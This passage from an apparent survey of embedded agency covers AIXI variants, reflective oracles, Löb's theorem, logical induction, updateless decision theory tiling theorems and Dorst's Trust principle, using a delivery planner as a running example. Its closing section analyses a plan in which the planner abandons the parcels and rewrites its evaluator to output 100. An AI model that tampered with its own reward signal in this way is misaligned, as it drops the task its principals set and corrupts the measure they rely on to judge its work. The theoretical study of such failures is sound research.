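AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, predicts observations and rewards but avoids modelling itself. It treats its actions as an input it controls. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room is worth 10, but half the time the radiation makes the robot do damage worth −50 instead. An agent like AIXI plans to behave properly once inside, so it scores going in at 10 and keeps going back. An agent that predicted its own conduct from experience would score going in at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20 and stay out.

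The most direct fix is to make AIXI predict the whole record of actions, observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They test it in a very simple environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action, so every second digit in a record such as 1 1 0 0 1 1 copies the one before it.

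Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule. However long the record, the probability it assigns to the correct reward keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1, so the product of the probabilities it gave to all the rewards so far falls towards 0. The original AIXI avoids this problem because it assigns the copying environment a fixed positive probability at the start. Its corresponding product never falls below that probability, whatever the actions.

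The bad sequences come from an adversary who reads the predictor's forecasts and chooses actions that keep the predictor unsure. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes them and the usual guarantees don't apply. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence by its own choices, so the theorem removes a guarantee but doesn't show that the agent would behave badly.

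They also found a partial repair. Some of the programs that the predictor considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Suppose it gives 0.6 to the correct digit and 0.02 to the other. Dividing both by their sum raises the first to about 0.97. With this correction, the predictor learns any deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance.

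### What a reflective oracle answers

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question, including some that no program can settle. For example, an oracle might report whether any ordinary program halts. It cannot do this for programs that consult it, because such a program could use the oracle to predict its own behaviour and then do the opposite. The usual solution is a hierarchy in which each oracle answers questions only about machines that use weaker oracles, similar to the descending sequence of formal systems that a proof-based planner uses.

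Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, instead define an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1 and may toss coins, and a probability p. The question is roughly whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers no.
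- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Each answer is independent of the others, even when a program asks the same question twice.

Now let M be a program designed to make the oracle wrong. M queries the oracle on whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

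1. Suppose 1 − x is greater than 1/2. The oracle must then answer yes, so x = 1. But that makes 1 − x equal to 0, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − x is less than 1/2. The oracle must then answer no, so x = 0. But that makes 1 − x equal to 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − x = 1/2, and x = 1/2. This is the case in which the oracle may answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

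The oracle answers yes half the time, and M outputs 1 half the time. These odds depend on the probability M asks about. If it were 0.9, the same argument would give 1 − x = 0.9, so the oracle would answer yes 10% of the time.

A deterministic oracle would fail here because M could reverse its answer. M can still reverse each answer from the random oracle, but the oracle is not wrong, since both answers are acceptable when the probability is exactly 1/2. M can also query the oracle about other values of p to narrow down its own probability to any precision. But it can never establish that the probability is exactly 1/2, so, unlike the road builders, it cannot have a special rule for that case.

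If the builders asked such an oracle which side they would choose and then chose the other, the accurate forecast would be 50% for each side, but the oracle wouldn't help a mapmaker who has to hand over a definite drawing.

### Choosing and learning with the oracle

An agent can use the oracle to compare two actions without simulating the other agents around it. In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. Suppose these have utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

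(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375,

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. The answer is no, so it takes action 0. If the utilities were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2, and the oracle's random answer would break the tie. The method assumes that the agent already has a model of what each action would cause, so it leaves open how to score an action that the agent knows it won't take.

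The ties matter in games such as Matching Pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If either player's choice were predictable, the other would exploit it, and the predictable player would then have a reason to change. With a reflective oracle, both players end up showing heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play.

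A reflective oracle also removes the failure that Wyeth and Hutter found. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a predictor whose hypotheses can use the oracle learns the copying rule, no matter how the other digits arise. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that gives probability 1 to each copied digit and uses the predictor's own forecast for every other digit. The predictor already considers this hypothesis, because the oracle makes the predictor's forecasts available to its hypotheses. The ordinary predictor has no such hypothesis, because its forecasts are harder to compute than its hypotheses are.

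Suppose describing this hypothesis takes 100 bits, so that it starts with a weight of 2^(−100). The predictor's probability for the whole record is then at least 2^(−100) times the hypothesis's. Both assign the same probabilities to the digits the rule doesn't cover, so those probabilities cancel. The product of the predictor's probabilities for the copied digits therefore never falls below 2^(−100). Since 0.9^658 is already smaller than this, the predictor can give a copied digit a probability below 90% at most 657 times, even in an endless record. This result does not show that an agent using these forecasts would choose well.

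### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers in the ordinary sense, and the original existence proof gave no way to construct one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends a 2016 result showing that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can make successive guesses that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell in general how close the current guess is.

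A program can decide in this sense whether another program halts. It guesses "no", runs the other program, and changes its guess to "yes" if that program stops. The guess changes at most once, and the final guess is correct. But while the guess is "no", an observer can't tell whether it is final. A planner with a deadline would have to act on its current guess, with no bound on the error.

The theory also assumes that all the agents use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real agents. Two agents with different oracles could break ties differently, and their predictions of each other might be inconsistent.

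These agents also have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and say it makes it unclear how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement. The delivery system's reason for rewriting its planner is that the current one is slow, and an agent that computes everything instantly would not have that reason.

### How far an agent should trust its own forecasts of itself

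Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses can use a reflective oracle. The agent can use the same oracle, so its hypotheses can describe its own behaviour. According to Wyeth, the construction relies on complete self-trust, meaning that the agent assumes it will keep choosing by the same method. If each choice is the best one given that the later choices will also be the best, the choices together form an optimal plan. The agent treats other agents as ordinary parts of its environment.

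Learning to predict other agents requires initial beliefs that give their actual strategies some positive probability, a condition known as a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange when the agents also reason about one another. If player 2 doesn't consider player 1's best strategy, we can add it, but this changes player 2's beliefs and perhaps its best strategy, which player 1 may not consider. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a shared reflective oracle already include the best responses to beliefs about those same strategies. Players with such beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in any repeated game whose rules they know.

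For players who don't know the rules, the paper uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts on it for a while. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1. However, a Nash equilibrium doesn't account for similarity between players. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, even if they are exact copies.

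Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and co-authors proposed in 2023, predicts its own later choices. It has one set of beliefs about the environment and another about its own policy, which it learns from its past actions. It plans only one step ahead, choosing the action that looks best if its predicted policy makes all the later choices. This replaces a computationally demanding search through future plans, and its designers claimed that its behaviour converges to that of an optimal planner.

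Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in this claim. The claim requires the agent's actual policy to be among those it considers possible, but the original paper gave no set of policies that meets this condition. Reflective oracles provide such a set. The claim also needs an assumption about what the agent expects after actions it doesn't take. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for any such agent, and Wyeth objects that making it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

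His example is an agent that wants to reach another island and swims very well. It could jump in and swim across, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, staying put is worth 0 and drowning is worth −100. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it would choose to sink, jumping in scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. It stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned the jump and the swim together would jump. But that agent would also keep going back into the radiation, as the robot does, because it never doubts that it will carry out its plan.

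Wyeth's own design, self-reflective AIXI, also plans one step ahead, but it has a single set of beliefs about both its actions and the environment, so it can learn that radiation corrupts its behaviour. Its decision rule is evidential, meaning that it scores an action by what it would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Wyeth at first offered a proof that such an agent is nearly optimal in a deterministic environment if it is confident enough that it will keep following its decision rule. He has since added a note saying that the proof is broken and that he doubts the theorem as stated.

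The swimmer can go wrong in the same way as the agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. Jumping always has a score, because the oracle-based predictor gives every finite history a probability above 0. But if the swimmer is 99.9% sure that it will follow its own rule and stay on the island, that score depends entirely on what it expects to happen in the other 0.1% of cases, and it may expect to sink.

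Because this agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are connected, its choice can be evidence about what a copy will do. Wyeth expects this to matter in games between copies but has not studied them. He also points out that, with a reflective oracle, the probabilities given by Self-AIXI's separate beliefs and by his agent's joint beliefs differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI could therefore also learn that its actions and its environment are connected, though it might need more evidence.

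### Agents that expect similar agents to act alike

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the case of similar agents in detail. Its embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent and its environment. The paper compares these agents to current AI agents built on large pretrained models, which also predict actions and observations with one model.

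Suppose such an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used for FairBot, and believes with probability q that the other player will make the same choice as it does. Cooperating then has an expected score of 2q, because the agent gets 2 if the other player also cooperates and 0 otherwise. Defecting has an expected score of q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better whenever q is above 3/4. At q = 0.9, cooperating scores 1.8 and defecting scores 1.2. For an agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, defecting always scores 1 more than cooperating.

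The belief in similarity can follow from the agents' prior, without a special assumption. The prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents needs only one description for both. If each agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take 2,000 bits, while two copies take little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues report a proof that such a prior always creates some connection between an agent's policy and its environment. However, the connection may not be real in a particular case. If the other player is unlike the agent and defects, an agent that cooperated gets 0.

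Meulemans and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs give some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent's own true behaviour, so their assumption about the world also covers self-trust. To meet this condition, they construct a predictor that can consider universes containing agents that use the same predictor, as an alternative to reflective oracles. They report that the agents then converge to "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's behaviour is close to the best response to its own beliefs. But those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so two copies could go on defecting because each wrongly expects the other to defect whatever it does. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to show that the agents converge to an equilibrium that reflects how similar they really are.

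## Relying on one's own future choices without proof

Most planners have to judge their later choices by probability, as the swimmer does when it stays on the island because it gives itself a 10% chance of sinking. The delivery system might be 95% confident, from past performance or a rough argument, that its rewritten planner will choose good routes, without having a proof. Löb's theorem prevents a planner from trusting itself based on proofs it has not seen. Whether it also prevents trust based on probabilities depends on which of the theorem's conditions probable belief satisfies.

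### Which of Löb's conditions fails

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Of the theorem's four conditions, the two in doubt are modus ponens for beliefs and positive introspection, which means that an agent believes it has the beliefs it has. Which of them fails depends on how much confidence counts as belief.

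Suppose an agent believes any statement to which it gives a probability of at least 0.9. Its beliefs then need not follow modus ponens. If A and "if A, then B" each have a probability of 0.9, each has a 10% chance of being false, so the probability of B may be only 0.8, which is too low for the agent to believe B. The proof of Löb's theorem applies modus ponens to beliefs several times, and the guaranteed probability can fall each time.

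If only a probability of 1 counts as belief, modus ponens holds, because a system that is certain of A and certain that A implies B is also certain of B. But positive introspection fails in a system that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz drafted in 2013. That system can be certain of a statement without being certain that it is certain, though it falls short by only an infinitesimal amount.

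### A small margin of error about oneself

Arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Christiano and his co-authors asked whether a formal language could instead describe the probabilities that an agent assigns to the sentences of that language. Let P(φ) be the agent's probability for φ, and let P('φ') be the expression in the agent's own language that refers to this number. Their reflection principle is:

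if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

In words, if the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. The converse holds for ranges that include their endpoints:

if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

So if the agent sees any chance that its probability lies in such a range, it does lie there.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the draft, illustrates the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call this sentence W. The agent's probability for it follows in three steps:

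1. Suppose P(W) is 0.29. The agent is then certain that its probability is below 0.3, which is what W states, so P(W) should be 1.
2. Suppose P(W) is 0.31. The agent is then certain that its probability is above 0.3, so P(W) should be 0.
3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3. The principle now makes the agent certain only that its probability is within ε of 0.3, for every ε above 0. It can give a 30% chance to being a tiny bit below 0.3 and a 70% chance to not being below it. W is true only in the first case, so its probability is 30%, as required.

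The agent can be certain that its probability for W lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but not that it is exactly 0.3. One commenter considers this a modest limitation, since programmers already avoid relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

Positive introspection fails for the sentence "The probability of this sentence is below 1." If the agent gave it a probability below 1, the agent would be certain of having done so, and therefore certain of the sentence. So the sentence's probability must be 1. But then the agent is also certain of what the sentence states, which is that the agent gives it a probability below 1.

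The draft proved that such probabilities exist but did not show how to compute them. The post says that resolving the Löbian obstacle would still require a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. The same probabilistic system is also subject to the procrastination paradox.

A commenter found that the five-and-ten problem also returns. Let G be the sentence "The probability of G is below 0.1", which must have a probability of 0.1. Action A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always pays $5. A is therefore worth 0.9 × $10 = $9. But the principle allows an agent that is almost certain to take B and believes that G would probably be true if it took A. If the agent puts that probability at 60%, it values A at 0.4 × $10 = $4 and takes B. This can happen because the principle constrains the agent's overall beliefs but hardly constrains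 what it believes would be true if it took an action it is almost certain not to take.

### Trusting tomorrow's probabilities

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, has a computable form of self-trust. It builds on the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept even though together they are certain to lose it money. The traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them would accept a Dutch book. Demski and colleagues explain that this argument assumes a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs, and that an agent that has not finished its calculations can't be expected to withstand such a bookmaker. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can make unlimited money from the agent.

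Let Pₙ be the agent's probabilities on day n, and let f(n) be a later day. In simplified form, the self-trust property is

Pₙ(φ | P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Given that its later probability for φ will be above p, the agent's current probability for φ is at least about p. This holds even if the agent doesn't know what it will learn or how it will reason in the meantime.

The property holds because a trader could otherwise exploit the agent's prices. Suppose that on Monday, a bet that pays $1 if φ is true costs 60 cents, and that the bet is cancelled and refunded unless Friday's probability for φ is above 0.8. The trader can buy the bet on Monday and, if it still stands on Friday, sell it for more than 80 cents. If it is cancelled, the trader loses nothing. A trader who could repeat this with enough sentences would make unlimited profits, so the agent's prices must eventually rule it out.

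The sign ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the property gives no guarantee for a particular day. The exact version also replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually over a small interval because, as with W, an agent can't be expected to get exact comparisons with its own probabilities right.

### Relying on an argument one has not seen

Mathematicians often estimate quantities they can't calculate or prove anything about. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 below N. The same reasoning predicts as many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but one of those two numbers must be even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. These estimates are useful, though a new argument can overturn them.

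In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the expression's value. They list six properties that a good estimator should have and know of no program that has all six.

They conjecture that such an estimator could trust itself. Suppose an argument shows that another argument exists that would convince the estimator that a quantity X is large. A self-trusting estimator would raise its estimate of X without waiting to see the second argument. A proof-based planner cannot take the similar step from "provable" to "true". But for the estimator, the existence of the unseen argument is only a reason to raise its estimate, and later arguments can outweigh it. The estimator need not assign a high probability to the general statement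 "if such an argument exists, X is large", so Löb's theorem does not seem to apply.

If the estimator also accepted the axioms of ZFC, it might conclude that they are almost certainly consistent:

1. ZFC can prove that, for each finite set of its axioms, it has a proof that those axioms are consistent.
2. The estimator treats the existence of a proof as persuasive, so it judges each finite set almost certainly consistent.
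3. There are only countably many finite sets of axioms, and countably many near-certainties of this kind combine into another, so ZFC as a whole is almost certainly consistent.

This resembles the move to a general statement that Weaver ruled out for consistent formal systems, but the estimator could withdraw its conclusion if someone found a contradiction. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this part of their work speculative. They also describe a simple opposing argument. ZFC allows infinitely many proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly would.

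A related requirement is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. With no further information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. The actual sum is 78. Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its estimate afterwards to be 90, because if it expected a higher one, its current estimate should already be higher.

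Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The requirement is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The delivery system would break this rule if it estimated ten hours for the job but predicted that another hour of analysis would raise the estimate to twelve. A stronger condition is that the estimator's other estimates should not help it predict the error in a given estimate either.

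But an estimator can satisfy the equation without reasoning well. It could treat questions about its own later estimates as a special case and return its present estimate. An estimator that returned 0 for everything would also pass. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider an accuracy test, which requires errors to average zero over a known range of problems. Even this test can be hard to pass. For one kind of problem, they show that computing an accurate estimate of a simple form is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

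### Choosing the response one would have committed to

Even if an agent trusts its later estimates, it may not be able to rely on its later choices, because it may then have a reason to act against its present plan. Suppose a predictor that is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But after heads, paying only loses $10. An agent whose decision theory first updates on what it has seen would refuse at that point, so before the toss it would want to bind itself to paying.

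Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. It picks the response that the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. Let π* be the agent's policy, which assigns an action to each observation, let u be its utility, and let E be the expected value under the agent's original beliefs. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, picks one action at a time:

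π*(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π*(o) = a).

The expectation covers every situation in which the agent's response to the observation o might matter, including the tails case in which the predictor considers that response. It does not condition on the agent having observed o.

This version has trouble when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each.

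Let q be the probability, under the agent's original beliefs, that its other choice is red. Pressing red is then worth 5q, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). Red looks better when

5q > 10(1 − q), that is, when q > 2/3.

At q = 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. An agent with this belief about both turns presses red twice and gets $5 when it could have had $10. Each choice is the best response to the other, so the agent's pessimism about its other choice is correct. If nobody told the agent which turn it was on, both choices would be the same response to the same observation, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

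Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, dates from 2010 and chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π with the highest E(u | π* = π).

The agent compares all four policies. Choosing green twice earns $10, choosing red twice earns $5, and either mixed policy earns nothing, so it chooses green twice. This solves the coordination problem, but the agent has to work out its response to every possible observation before it acts on any of them.

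### Three theorems about leaving oneself alone

Demski and colleagues use the two versions to give the first published tiling results for UDT that they know of. By their definition, an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it would not prefer to modify that other self, given the chance. The definition also covers trust between different agents, such as a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system, or an AI system that leaves a person free to correct it.

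In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to give particular responses to particular observations. Each such action has a harmless double, which looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, if a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, the double is pretending to use it. Every policy also has an effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

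The first theorem, on UDT 1.1, assumes policy fairness, meaning that the expected utility of a policy depends only on its effective policy. Under this assumption, an environment may punish an agent for walking east, but not for the chip it runs on or the programming language it uses. No tiling theorem could hold without some assumption like this, because the environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves.

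UDT 1.1 provably never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any self-modifying policy has an effective policy that contains no self-modification and, by fairness, is worth just as much. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes all the agent's responses and no part of the agent has to trust another. They also consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent this way.

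**UDT 1.0 with coordinated policies.** The second theorem keeps policy fairness and adds policy coordination. This assumption states that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions, judged singly, is at least as good as the agent's own action. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that after some observation, UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every other kind.
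2. By fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy.
3. By coordination, the effective policy's action after that observation is at least as good as the self-modifying one.
4. But the effective policy contains no self-modifying actions, which contradicts step 1.

The coordination assumption excludes cases like the button case, where pressing green twice is the better policy but, at q = 0.8, each green press scores lower than a red one. If the agent could press green and also force its other choice to be green, it would expect $10 and strictly prefer to do so. Demski and colleagues object to their own theorem because it assumes that the agent considers its decisions good. They wanted to explain how the agent could reach that view by reasoning about how it decides.

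**UDT 1.0 with reasoning about its own procedure.** The third theorem replaces both assumptions with five others:

- *Limited self-modification*: a self-modifying action changes exactly one response. It cannot change the response that it is itself part of, or force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: forcing a response is worth the same as performing the harmless double when the agent would give that response anyway.
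- *Faith in joint argmax*: suppose the agent works out the best pair of actions for now and later. If it assumes only that its later action will be "whatever that calculation picks", it expects at least as much as from the best pair stated explicitly.
- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action which looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will choose.

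Suppose the delivery system considers an edit tonight that would force it to take the river route tomorrow. The proof compares this edit with leaving tomorrow's choice open:

1. By fairness, making the edit is worth the same as doing its harmless double tonight and taking the river route tomorrow.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of actions for tonight and tomorrow, where tonight's action is not a self-modification.
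3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best action tonight combined with "whatever the joint calculation picks" tomorrow.
4. By action coordination, the system can replace this phrase with "whatever UDT 1.0 picks".
5. By knowledge of its decision procedure, the system already expects to do whatever UDT 1.0 picks, so it can drop the condition.
6. The edit is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves tomorrow's choice open.

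The system reaches this conclusion without predicting tomorrow's route, so this theorem comes closest to Vingean reflection. The third step is the demanding one, because it assumes that the system never expects less from its own future calculation than from the best option. Without that assumption, the system could prefer the edit. Suppose the river route is worth 10 and the hill route 6, but the system sees a 10% chance that tomorrow's calculation will pick the hill route by mistake. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, and the edit is worth 10, so the system prefers the edit.

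The agent may not know what its later action will be, but its estimate of that action's value has to be at least as high as if it knew. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call the requirement almost a violation of the principle that a trustor need not predict the trustee.

They name two other weaknesses. First, the limits on self-modification are severe. They expect that a better proof could relax these limits but not remove them, because an agent that learns from experience can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time. Second, the proof needs probabilities about the agent's own expected values. The 2013 reflection principle might supply these, but nobody can compute it.

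The five assumptions are about the agent's beliefs, which can be wrong. The robot that keeps entering radioactive rooms is also sure that it will follow its decision procedure, but radiation corrupts it anyway. An agent could satisfy all five assumptions, choose not to modify itself and still choose badly. The theorems rule out only a *strict* preference for self-modification, so an agent that considered a change and its harmless double equally good might still make the change.

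A more realistic theorem would have to cover uncertainty about the results of calculations the agent has not finished. Demski and colleagues want to use logical induction for this, but UDT acts on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet done any computation. They want the agent to act as though it had updated on later calculations whenever that would benefit it.

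They illustrate this with a version of the coin game in which the coin is biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11. But if the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. UDT therefore uses evidence when the predictor bases its prediction on that same evidence.

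Nobody has shown how to get the same behaviour for calculations. One obstacle is that UDT needs a probability for each belief state the agent might reach, and a sentence describing such a state is far longer than any sentence a logical inductor has yet assigned a probability to. Eisenstat has proposed a modification to address this, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that it would support a tiling theorem if combined with further coherence rules.

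### Deferring to a judgement one doubts

Philosophers have studied a similar question about people, who have to rely on their own judgement while knowing that it can be wrong. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a reflection principle for future selves. If P is your present probability and P′ your later one, then

P(A | P′(A) = t) = t.

Supposing that you will later be 70% confident of rain, you should be 70% confident of it now. Logical induction satisfies an approximate, one-sided form of this principle. If the principle holds for every level of confidence, your current probability equals the expected value of your later probability, so you should not expect it to rise or fall on average.

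In *Evidence*, Dorst asks how far you should defer to the opinion your present evidence supports when you are unsure what that opinion is. Let P(A) now stand for the probability of A that your evidence supports, whatever its value. Under the corresponding form of reflection, P(A | P(A) is between l and h) should also be between l and h.

This fails in a simple case. Suppose the evidence supports either your opinions or Imani's, and call the person whose opinions it supports the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and you think there is a 50% chance that she is. If you learn that the expert is 50% confident that Imani is the expert, then under reflection you should also be 50% confident that she is. But Imani is 100% confident, so you must be the expert, and the probability that she is the expert is 0. Dorst proves more generally that anyone who follows this form of reflection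 has to be certain that the expert has no doubt about being the expert.

His replacement, which he calls Trust, uses only a lower limit:

P(A | P(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If you learn that your evidence supports a confidence of at least 70% in A, you should be at least 70% confident in A. The full principle requires the same after you take any further information into account. In Imani's case, if the expert is at least 70% confident that Imani is the expert, then the expert is Imani, so you should be certain of it. The argument against reflection relied on learning that the expert's confidence was *not* higher.

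Trust allows self-doubt, but it ties your confidence in a claim to your confidence about what your evidence supports. If you should be at least 90% confident that your evidence supports at least 90% confidence in A, you should be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confident in A. Similarly, if you should be only 10% confident in A, you should be at most 50% confident that your evidence supports at least 20% confidence in A.

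Trusting a judgement also doesn't require copying its exact figure. *Local Trust*, a post based on related work by Dorst and co-authors, gives the example of a weather forecaster called Alice:

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

If Alice is slightly overconfident, you should perhaps be only 70% confident of rain when she says 75%. But for a bet on rain at any odds, you would do at least as well on average by letting her decide as by choosing without her forecast. You would do better by hearing her forecast and correcting it yourself. A planner could likewise leave a decision to its later self while expecting that self to be slightly overconfident. This trust can also be limited to one subject, because Alice's skill at forecasting rain is no reason to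 consult her about share prices.

### Whether to use free evidence

Dorst uses the value of evidence to argue for Trust. Suppose the ring road takes four hours if it is clear and eight if it is jammed, with equal chances, and a side route always takes five. Without checking the traffic, the delivery system should take the side route. If it can check without losing time, it can take the ring road when it is clear and the side route when it is jammed, for an average of 4.5 hours. But if it expected to choose the wrong route in each case after checking, it would average 6.5 hours and should not check.

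An extreme case of such distrust involves two people, Sybil and Phan, who share the same evidence. One of them has the opinions that the evidence supports, and each is 90% confident that the other is that person. If it is Phan, the evidence supports his view that it is probably Sybil, and if it is Sybil, the evidence supports her view that it is probably Phan. A person who followed the evidence would therefore bet on the wrong name and be certain to lose a dollar if offered an even $1 bet on either name, even with the option not to bet. Dorst concludes that no theory of rational belief should allow this, and Trust rules it out.

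He proves that if you should always expect free evidence to lead to choices at least as good as any fixed option, then Trust must hold, both for your present evidence and for any fuller evidence. He proves the converse for a wide class of models, in which doubt about what to think comes from doubt about what to be certain of, and conjectures that the converse holds in general. An agent that breaks Trust will therefore face some decision in which it expects to do better by ignoring free evidence.

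The result assumes that gathering the evidence uses no time or other resources, that the agent uses the evidence correctly, and that doing so doesn't change the agent's values. A system that plans to rewrite itself can't assume any of this. An hour of analysis delays the parcels, and the new planner may misread the traffic or count an address as delivered when it isn't. Such a system can satisfy Trust and still have good reason not to hand over a decision.

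Trust also conflicts with self-reference. Let W be the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". W is false whenever the agent's probability for it is at least 0.3, so the agent's probability for W conditional on that is 0, but Trust requires at least 0.3. If the agent is certain that its probability for W is below 0.3, it is also certain of W, which violates Trust's corresponding requirement for probabilities below 0.3. Dorst sets aside a self-referential announcement of this kind because a similar one could tell you to believe a contradiction. W is harder to set aside because any agent that can reason about arithmetic and its own probabilities can construct it using the diagonal lemma. A threshold that takes effect gradually, as in logical induction, avoids the conflict.

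## Judging a plan that changes the evaluator

An agent that relies on its later choices usually assumes that it will keep judging them by the same standard. But the evaluator is part of the system, so a plan can rewrite it. Suppose the delivery system compares two plans. Plan A delivers the parcels, which the present evaluator scores 10. Plan B leaves the parcels in the depot, which the present evaluator scores 0, and rewrites the evaluator to output 100 whatever happens.

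If the system picks the plan that leads to the highest output from whatever evaluator it has afterwards, it compares 10 with 100 and picks B. If it predicts the outcome of each plan and scores both with its present evaluator, it compares 10 with 0 and picks A. Both versions can forecast perfectly, and both predict that B leaves the parcels in the depot.

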